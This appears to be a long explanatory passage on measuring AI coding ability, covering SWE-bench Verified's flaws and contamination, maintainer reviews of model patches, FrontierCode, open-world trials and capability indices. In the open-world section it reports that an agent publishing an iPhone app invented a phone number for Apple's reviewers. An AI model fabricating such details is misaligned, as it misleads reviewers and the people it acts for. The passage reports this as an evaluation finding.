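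## SWE-bench Verified: tracking AI programming on past software fixes

SWE-bench Verified tests how well AI models fix bugs in existing software. It has 500 problems that programmers fixed years ago in open-source projects, and a computer grades each model's solutions by running tests on them. These problems are much closer to paid work than the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. Makers of AI models have quoted their scores since OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and advised other developers to do the same.

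### From a bug report to a score

Jimenez and colleagues built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from 12 projects written in the programming language Python. The projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users can also report bugs, and GitHub calls these reports issues. A test on one issue goes as follows:

1. The model receives the text of the issue. One of them asks that the login function of Django, a toolkit for building websites, stop searching its database when nobody has entered a username.
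2. The model also receives the project's code as it stood just before someone fixed the issue.
3. The model searches the code, edits it and submits its changes, known as a patch. Django's programmers had fixed the login function by adding two lines, which end the search early if the username or password is missing.
4. A computer applies the model's patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of them failed on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others passed before and should still pass, which guards against patches that break something else.
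5. The model solves the problem only if every test passes. Its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

The hidden tests come from the projects, whose programmers wrote them to check their own fixes and didn't have to allow for other correct solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported that many tests were too specific, or even unrelated to the issue, and that many descriptions were too vague. OpenAI therefore asked 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the original 2,294 problems. Three developers independently judged each of these, and OpenAI kept 500.

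These 500 problems made it easy to compare companies' models because anyone could download them and grade a model automatically, without paying experts to read code or arguing with competitors about the experts' verdicts. Chance typically moves a score near 50 percent by about two points either way, compared with five points for the 100 sentences in DARPA's 1987 speech test.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

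| Date | Score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 33.2% | GPT-4o |
| February 2025 | 62.3%, or 70.2% with custom software | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| August 2025 | 74.9% | Best at the time |
| February 2026 | 80.9% | Best at the time |
| June 2026 | 95.0% | Claude Fable 5 |

The two earliest rows come from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), and the next two from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Digital Applied (2026) lists the score for Claude Fable 5 and a slightly lower one, 93.9 percent, for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations.

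The best score rose by 6 points in the six months before OpenAI's announcement, and then by 14 points in less than four months. The benchmark is now close to saturation. Fable 5 and Mythos Preview differ by five or six problems out of 500, which is too few to tell which model is better at programming.

### Different software around the same model

The problems and the pass rule are the same for everyone, but testers choose most of the other conditions. A language model only produces text, so it needs surrounding software, often called a scaffold, to open files, run commands and save changes. Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, give three examples of how much this software matters:

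| Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% with SWE-Agent | 33.2% with Agentless |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2% with custom software |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% in Epoch AI's test | 57.6% in DeepSeek's own test |

The two DeepSeek scores are almost 25 points apart, more than the best score rose between August 2025 and June 2026. Makers also train their models to work with some tools better than others. In Epoch AI's runs, some models often failed to use the tools they were given, and each such failure counted as an unsolved problem.

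Testers may also give a model several attempts. Some scaffolds write several patches and choose one to submit. If a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, and the scaffold could always recognise a correct patch, three attempts would raise its chance of success from 50 to 87.5 percent. No scaffold chooses that well, but even an imperfect choice raises the score, and the extra attempts cost money that the score doesn't include.

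Some published results don't cover all 500 problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives results for 484, because the other 16 did not run reliably on its computers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. These omissions probably change scores very little. When Epoch AI recalculated another model's score without the 16 problems, the score changed by 0.1 points. The difference could in principle be larger, since a model that scored 75 percent on 477 problems could score anywhere from 71.5 to 76 percent on the full set.

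A bigger break came in February 2026, when Epoch AI improved its scaffold and raised the limit on how much text a model could process. The same models then scored significantly higher. Epoch AI retested the most important models and removed the older results from its main chart, because plotting both together would have made the change in testing look like progress in the models.

SWE-bench has something like SPEC's base score, which limits how much testers can tune. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reported that the official leaderboard's maintainers had tested the current models themselves, all with one simple agent (a program that lets a model act step by step). This makes the models easier to compare, although it favours those that work well with a simple agent. A company that uses a model inside its maker's own coding software may care more about the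 model's score with that software, the equivalent of SPEC's peak score.

### OpenAI's audit

Slow progress towards 80 percent led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. It picked out 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138, or 59.4 percent:

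- In 49 problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One issue asked a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests looked for a function named get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a patch that did the same job under another name would fail.
- In 26 problems, the tests checked for things the description left out. The original patch for one mathematics program had fixed three issues. The model was told about one of them, but the tests covered all three.
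- The other 7 had various other faults.

The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because a model had struggled with them. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 percent of all 500. This is still well above the 5 to 10 percent that Brand and Denain estimated eight months earlier, after finding 14 flawed problems among 40 that none of five leading systems could solve.

OpenAI also looked for contamination, after noticing that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django setting, edit_only, that the problem description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had introduced a setting of that name around version 4.1, so it evidently had information about later versions of Django than the one it was supposed to fix.

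To check more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out anything they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix to Django's login function, including the exact new condition, from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of another fix when given the problem's ID number.

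This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. Brand and Denain had already rated the risk of contamination as high, because all 12 projects are public and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI also had a stake in the matter. Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history, so OpenAI lost little by abandoning it. But OpenAI had assembled the benchmark itself, the audit included evidence against OpenAI's own model, and anyone can check the audit's examples in the public data.

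If all 82 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered flawed were impossible to solve, no model could honestly score above 83.6 percent. The best score in February was just below that, but Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0 percent in June. It failed at most 25 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of those 82. A commenter on Brian Lovin's website made a similar calculation and asked whether the audit was wrong or the scores were obtained dishonestly. Another replied that Anthropic's report on Mythos had made a convincing case that the scores remain valid after accounting for contamination.

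OpenAI called the flawed problems extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable without having memorised the fix. A good programmer can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from a project's conventions, and a model that remembers the project's later history can do so more often. Whether or not Fable 5 memorised fixes, a score of 95 percent doesn't mean that it can fix 95 percent of new bugs from their descriptions.

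OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvement and increasingly reflect how much models saw the benchmark in training. By September 2026 Epoch AI had labeled the benchmark "Flawed", though its page still gave the old error estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, on which its probing had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. But according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's original setup gave the agent access to the project's full history, which could include the fix. The centre had to hide the history and block internet access. Epoch AI takes the same precautions with SWE-bench Verified.

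### What kind of work the 500 problems cover

Most of the problems are small. The developers who reviewed them in 2024 estimated that a programmer familiar with the project could fix 39 percent in under 15 minutes and another 52 percent within an hour. They expected only three of the 500 to take more than four hours. About 87 percent are bug fixes, and nearly half come from Django.

Much of this comes from how the problems were selected. Each needed a clear description, an accepted fix and new tests that came with the fix, which favours small, isolated bugs. Programmers also design new features, reorganise old code and work out what a vague request means, often in private code that no model has seen. This work is much harder to grade well automatically, so a benchmark is less likely to include it.

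Even for small bugs, a patch that passes the tests may not be accepted. The maintainers who decide which changes go into an open-source project care whether a patch works, but also whether it is easy to read, follows the project's conventions and will cause trouble later.

### Maintainers judge the patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much difference this makes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed five models' patches for 95 problems. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025). The maintainers did not know whether a human or a model had written each patch. They said whether they would accept it or ask for changes, and gave their main reason.

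METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. Some rejections must reflect differences in taste or changed standards, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50 percent.

Of the models' 475 patches, 265 (56 percent) passed the tests. The maintainers accepted a little under 40 percent of the patches that passed, just over half the rate for human patches. METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. On that assumption, the models' adjusted acceptance rate over all the problems was 24 percentage points below their benchmark score, which was about 1.8 times as high.

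The 68 percent figure is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. The true value could plausibly lie between 55 and 81 percent, which would put the models at roughly 50 to 70 percent of the human rate, a large gap at either end of the range.

Poor style was one reason for rejection, but some patches broke other code or didn't fix the reported bug. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Someone who has to maintain the code for years might therefore prefer Opus 4.

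METR showed that the benchmark overstated acceptance rates, but its evidence was too weak to establish that the overstatement was growing. Benchmark scores rose faster than acceptance rates, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the best models of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects acceptance rates rose faster.

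METR also does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. Each model had a single attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The study favored the models in one respect, because METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, even though real projects often require tests. METR still thinks benchmarks are useful for comparing models. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, when the best scores were below 81 percent, so today's models may do better with maintainers as well.

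METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, for 27 problems. They found a valid patch for only one of the problems, or 3.7 percent. With so few cases, the true figure could be as high as 19 percent, still far below OpenAI's 59.4 percent. But OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while METR checked whether the rejected patches themselves were acceptable, and a patch can fail an unfair test and still be bad. OpenAI had also deliberately chosen hard problems.

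Acceptance is not quite the same as usefulness either. In another study, from early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The best models at the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified on their own, and models have improved a great deal since. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases from software, medicine, education and law in which benchmark results and practical value diverged. In one, nearly 40 percent of the programs an AI assistant wrote had security weaknesses. They looked for failures, so their cases show what can go wrong but not how often.

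### FrontierCode: grading by a maintainer's standards

Asking maintainers to review every patch from every new model would be slow and expensive. Cognition, the company behind the AI programmer Devin, has tried to write down maintainers' standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours on the 150 tasks in the first version.

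For each task the maintainer lists criteria and marks some of them as blockers, meaning that a patch which fails one of them can't be accepted. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Several kinds of check decide whether it meets them:

- Ordinary tests check whether the patch works and whether older functions still do.
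- The model has to write its own tests, and these must fail on the old code. A test that passes before the bug is fixed can't have detected it.
- Limits on the files and lines changed catch patches that alter more than they need to.
- An AI model judges readability and style from written instructions.
- Another AI model adjusts the tests when a correct solution uses different names. This would have helped with the get_annotation problem in SWE-bench Verified.

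One task is to write a new function that handles every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning and the old method for the other lines. The program's output is the same, so ordinary tests would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first lines would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

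Some maintainers would be less strict. METR's results suggest that maintainers disagree even about good human patches. Fixed criteria still reflect one person's taste, but they apply it to every model, so that taste affects the level of the scores more than the comparison between models.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) announced a new version of the benchmark on 27 October, with larger tasks, 55 percent more projects, 43 percent more blockers and more weight on thoroughness. For example, if an issue mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the model should find and fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 led at first with 45.5 percent. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1 percent, the best result in Anthropic's launch comparison (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An acceptable solution can lose points for style, so the share of acceptable solutions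 is at least as high as the score, and probably higher.

FrontierCode also offers a rough check on the older benchmark's rankings. In June 2026, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6, 82.6 and 80.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified. They ranked in the same order on the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks, with scores of 13.4, 6.3 and 4.7 percent. Three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence that SWE-bench Verified scores still measured something besides exposure.

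### What realistic grading costs

Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't download them and repeat a test as they can with SWE-bench Verified. They have to trust a company that sells its own coding agent, although Cognition lets other model makers use the evaluation. Replacing an AI judge with a newer model could also change the scores of identical patches. Cognition runs each model five times and averages the results to reduce the effect of chance differences between runs.

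Scores here also depend on how the models are run. Cognition tests each model at every available level of reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works before it answers, and reports the score from the best level. This makes the result closer to SPEC's peak score than to its base score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the models also ran in different coding software, such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin. Version 1.1 let agents use the internet but gave a zero to any run in which the agent looked up solutions.

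FrontierCode has also changed quickly. The first version appeared in June 2026, and version 2.0 came less than five months later. Cognition published scores for eight models on both 1.1 and 2.0:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 0.83 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 0.80 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 0.48 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 0.60 |
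| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 0.55 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 0.52 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 0.44 |

The new version separates the models much better. The best and worst of the eight are now 28 points apart, compared with 11 before. It also ranks 24 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as before. The main exception is SWE-2, which fell from third place to sixth.

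But no single factor converts old scores into new ones. A model that scored 50 percent on version 1.1 would score 42 percent on version 2.0 if its score fell in the same proportion as Opus 5.5's, and 20 percent if it fell in the same proportion as Kimi K3's. These ratios vary far more than those ServeTheHome found between two SPEC suites. An average ratio is therefore not enough to link the two versions of FrontierCode, which would take a better method, such as those used for the combined capability indices. A chart of the raw scores would show the top score falling in October 2026 only because the test changed.

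### The case for open-ended trials

FrontierCode is still a benchmark, with prepared tasks and fixed criteria. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that people should also run open-world evaluations, in which they give AI agents a few long, messy real-world jobs and study closely what happens.

They argue, in part, that a task precise enough for automatic grading is also precise enough for a developer to train on, which is a version of Goodhart's law. They also argue that benchmarks can understate what models can do. An agent may fail because it can't pass a website's check for human users, or because it runs out of budget, and with hundreds of tasks nobody has time to step in. SWE-bench Verified both overstates and understates ability, because it passed patches that maintainers would reject and some of its tests reject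 patches that work.

Cost is another reason benchmarks can understate ability. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Five hundred tasks on that scale would cost $10 million per model. Benchmarks therefore have to use smaller tasks, so they can't measure what a model might achieve with more time and money.

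In their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write and sign the program, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through the review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The trial cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on writing the app, and nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

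They also found in the logs that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown. They told Apple about the results four weeks before publishing them, because agents may soon be able to submit apps in large numbers. Such early warnings are the best argument for these trials. One success shows that something is possible, and a company or regulator may need to know that long before agents can do it reliably.

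One success is weak evidence of reliability, though, because an agent that can publish an app only one time in five could still succeed in a single trial. One attempt each is also too few to rank two models, since chance differences between runs can be larger than the difference between the models. Human help makes the comparison even less reliable, because a tester who steps in more often will get better results.

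One-off trials can't form a yearly series either. Kapoor and colleagues concede that even repeating the same task a year later would not give a comparable result, because the agent could find more information online, perhaps including a published account of the earlier trial. Apple might also have changed its forms or its review. Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks, and ask testers to publish their logs, costs and every human intervention. Where the budget allows, they also want success rates over repeated attempts. That would make it easier to compare agents tested at about the same time, but a yearly trend would still need fixed tasks and surroundings.

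## Capability indices: one scale for AI models tested on changing benchmarks

AI models soon outgrow a fixed set of tasks. SWE-bench Verified was close to saturation within two years, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) says that most recent benchmarks saturate within one to two years. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 highly saturated. Age made little difference, with about 43 percent of the benchmarks less than two years old saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old.

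No single benchmark can distinguish between models across the whole period. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. On WinoGrande, an older and much easier test, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks.

Capability indices combine results from many benchmarks into one number per model, which is meant to keep models comparable as the benchmarks change. The Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index each handle these changes differently.

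### Linking an old test to a new one

An average ratio, the simplest way to link SPEC's processor suites, works badly for percentages. Ho and colleagues instead adapted item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. They assume that every model has an ability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

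This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0 and a new one has a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 1:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model of ability 2 | 88% | 27% |
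| Model of ability 4 | 98% | 73% |
| Difference | 10 points | 46 points |

The old test shows 10 points of progress and the new one 46, but the index rises by 2 units in both cases.

In practice, researchers know only the scores and have to work backwards. If p is the score, the formula can be rearranged as

α(C − D) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A model that scores 88 percent on the old test is therefore 2 units above that test's difficulty. If the same model scores 27 percent on the new test, it is 1 unit below the new test's difficulty, so the new test must be 3 units harder. A later model that scores 73 percent on the new test is 1 unit above its difficulty, or 4 units above the old test's. Nobody has to run the later model on the old test, because the first model's scores already give the difference in difficulty between the two tests.

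The same approach works fairly well for the two versions of FrontierCode, which no average ratio could link. If both versions follow the formula, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) on version 2.0 is a straight-line function of the same quantity on version 1.1. A line fitted to the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 has a slope of about 3.2, so version 2.0 separates these models much more sharply than version 1.1 does. The line predicts the version 2.0 scores of five of the other six models to within 4 points. The exception is SWE-2, which scored 24 percent against a predicted 31.

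### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues first applied the method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores that covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They looked for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all these scores together. The calculation uses no release dates or figures on computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

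Epoch AI now runs the method as a public index, and its *Overview* lists 41 component benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 165 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above a model at 135, but it makes no sense to call the model at 165 10 percent more capable than GPT-5.

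Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty but different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but raising a model's score from 20 to 80 percent takes a gain of about 35 index points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is better at separating models of nearly equal ability, but it saturates sooner.

These are some of the models that set a record, in a table from Epoch AI that runs to August 2026:

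| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The highest index score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the best models would go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI in about 11 months and on WeirdML in two and a half years.

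The index shows progress over time more reliably than it ranks the top models. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are within 1.5 points of each other, and each score has an uncertainty interval about 6 points wide. The 36-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 is far larger than that uncertainty.

Epoch AI recalculates all scores together when new results come in. It warns that an old model's score can therefore change even if nobody has retested it. Gemini 3 Pro had 153.99 points in an Epoch AI analysis and has 153.06 in the table with the 2026 models. Comparisons between models from different years should use scores from the same edition of the index.

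### What linking assumes

Linking two tests requires models that took both and scored neither very low nor very high. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent. Even so, the difficulty of new benchmarks is uncertain. When nearly every model scores close to zero, a hard test looks the same as an extremely hard one, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

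The method also assumes that a benchmark is equally difficult for all models of the same ability. Contamination breaks this assumption and can bias the whole series. In the example above, suppose the linking model has memorised some answers and scores 95 percent on the old test instead of 88. Its ability now appears to be 2.9 units above the old test's difficulty, and it is still 1 unit below the new test's. The new test therefore looks 3.9 units harder than the old one instead of 3, and every model that took only the new test gains 0.9 units over the older models.

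One such model among dozens would have little effect on the index. But old tests have usually been public for longer than new ones, so contamination will tend to bias the links in the same direction. An index that links many generations of tests could then overstate progress, much as a chart of linked SPEC scores would.

Differences in testing also affect the index. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but it takes other scores from developers and outside leaderboards, which may use different software around the model. Developers may also report only their best results. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are tuned more aggressively for benchmarks than proprietary ones. If so, the index understates how far open-weight models trail the best proprietary models.

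The assumption that one number can describe a model is the hardest to defend. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Several Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If Epoch AI added several programming benchmarks and no image benchmarks, Claude models would probably rise in the index without any change to the models. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would roughly double its influence, because the method uses each benchmark's average score rather than results on individual questions.

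Still, the single number predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounts for an average of 81 percent of the variation between models.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures ability in human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which its success rate is 50%.

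The calculation resembles Epoch AI's, but the time people need takes the place of an estimated difficulty:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would complete 86 percent of 15-minute tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 14 percent of 16-hour tasks. A user who needs it to succeed four times out of five could give it only tasks of up to about 24 minutes. A two-hour horizon is therefore a poor guide to how long the model can be left to work alone. It also doesn't show how long the model itself takes.

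Hours are easier to interpret than index points, and an hour of human work is the same unit in every edition. But the estimate depends on which tasks METR uses and whom it asks to do them, since someone who knows a program well will fix it faster than a newcomer. If METR changes the tasks, it has to re-estimate older models' horizons on the new set before anyone can compare them with those of later models.

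To check how closely the two measures agree, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts their index into time horizons. They fitted it on about 60 percent of the models in METR's data and tested it on the rest. It explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while individual benchmarks with enough data typically explained 62 percent. The formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 3 hours.

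When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, at 14 points a year the horizon would double about every four months, and Claude Fable 5's would be almost six times GPT-5's. These figures are converted from index scores rather than measured, and the conversion may fail for models much stronger than those used to fit it.

Both measures also show progress speeding up in 2024, but by different amounts. Epoch AI found that its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April, and that METR's horizon began to grow 40 percent faster in October. The agreement is useful because the method Ho and colleagues used to detect a speed-up is unreliable by itself. In simulated data with no speed-up, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

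The apparent size of the speed-up depends partly on the scale. The index counts equal steps on its S-shaped curve as equal progress, while the horizon counts each doubling of task length that way. Neither is the only reasonable choice, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index. It takes a weighted average of each model's scores on a set of tests. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, counts for 15 percent of the index.

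The firm keeps the index difficult by replacing the tests. It has issued seven versions since the beginning of August 2026, and none of the nine current tests appeared in the same form in the January version. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because it was saturated. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40 percent, to make it harder for developers to train for them. The firm had delayed updates to keep the index stable while several major models came out.

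Because the index doesn't link its versions, the same model can have very different scores:

| Model | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Best models in January 2026 | 73 (version 3) | 50 or below (version 4.0) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (version 4.1.1) | 51 (version 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 (version 4.3) | 57 (version 5) |

The January figures come from VentureBeat. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the score of 63 for Claude Opus 5 in August, and Artificial Analysis reported the 51 about a month later. GPT-6 Astra's score rose, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. A chart that mixed these versions of the index would show Claude Opus 5 getting worse and GPT-6 Astra getting better, although neither model had changed.

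The gaps between models also change. GPT-6 Astra led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 4 points on version 4.2 and by 6 on version 4.3. Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on version 4.2 and tied it on version 4.3.

It is safest to compare scores only within one version of an index. Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who keeps a public gallery of language models, stores the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately. If a model has no score on the new version, he leaves the entry blank instead of converting the old score. Artificial Analysis can extend the new series backwards by running older models on the current tests, but only while developers still offer those models.

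A weighted average is easier to check than a linked index, because anyone can see which tests raised a score. But a test's stated weight can be a poor guide to how much it changes the index. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, counts for 15 percent, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models work through a computer's command line, counts for 10 percent. GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor by about 90 rating points on AA-Briefcase and 19 percentage points on Terminal-Bench. The current formula subtracts 500 from the AA-Briefcase rating and divides by 2,000, so the 90-point gain adds only 0.7 points to the index. The Terminal-Bench gain adds 1.9, despite that test's smaller weight.

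### Does one number measure one ability?

A combined score makes most sense if its components measure something in common. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. If these groupings were accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

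Scores on capability benchmarks with different labels often matched about as well as scores on benchmarks with the same label. This makes it harder to measure reasoning separately from knowledge, but it supports the idea of a single capability index.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, so a combined safety score would need much more justification. BBQ-accuracy, for example, is meant to measure bias, but its rankings were closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. A better score may therefore partly reflect better reasoning, yet Desai and colleagues note that BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias test that developers report for new commercial models.

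In some cases, a test's format mattered more than its subject. Scores on two multiple-choice tests on different subjects could agree more closely than scores on two tests of the same subject in different formats.

The evidence for a single index has limits. The open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, so size probably explains much of the agreement, as in the comparison of 24 benchmarks by Zhang and colleagues. Desai and colleagues also excluded tasks with several rounds of interaction, which make up much of the current Artificial Analysis index.

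*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that a total score needs evidence that its questions measure one thing, and that researchers can't provide that evidence without each model's answer to each question. The paper presents an archive of more than 10 million such answers. Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks don't publish individual answers.

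Benchmark papers also often don't report how much of a difference in results could be due to chance, which matters when the difference is small. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Epoch AI's intervals help here, but they don't show how the index would change with different benchmarks.

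### What linking cannot add

Linking can make scores from different years comparable, but it can't measure anything that all the tests leave out. When researchers put Europe's old and new car tests on one scale, official emissions still fell much faster than emissions on the road. A capability index could similarly overstate progress in real use if models improved faster on benchmarks than at work.

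Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are often unrealistic and probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Most AI benchmarks also give the model a clear task and everything needed to complete it, whereas an employee may have to find out what a client wants, wait for a colleague's answer or notice that an instruction is wrong.

To look for signs of this problem in its own tasks, METR rated them on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or a lack of clear feedback. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length, so a horizon measured on tidy tasks may overstate what they can do on messy ones. But success rates rose at about the same pace on both, so tidy tasks may still show the right trend.

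This is encouraging evidence for METR's trend, but none of the tasks had more than half of the 16 features, and much real work is messier than that. The evidence also dates from 2025, when models were much weaker.

### Tests built from paid work

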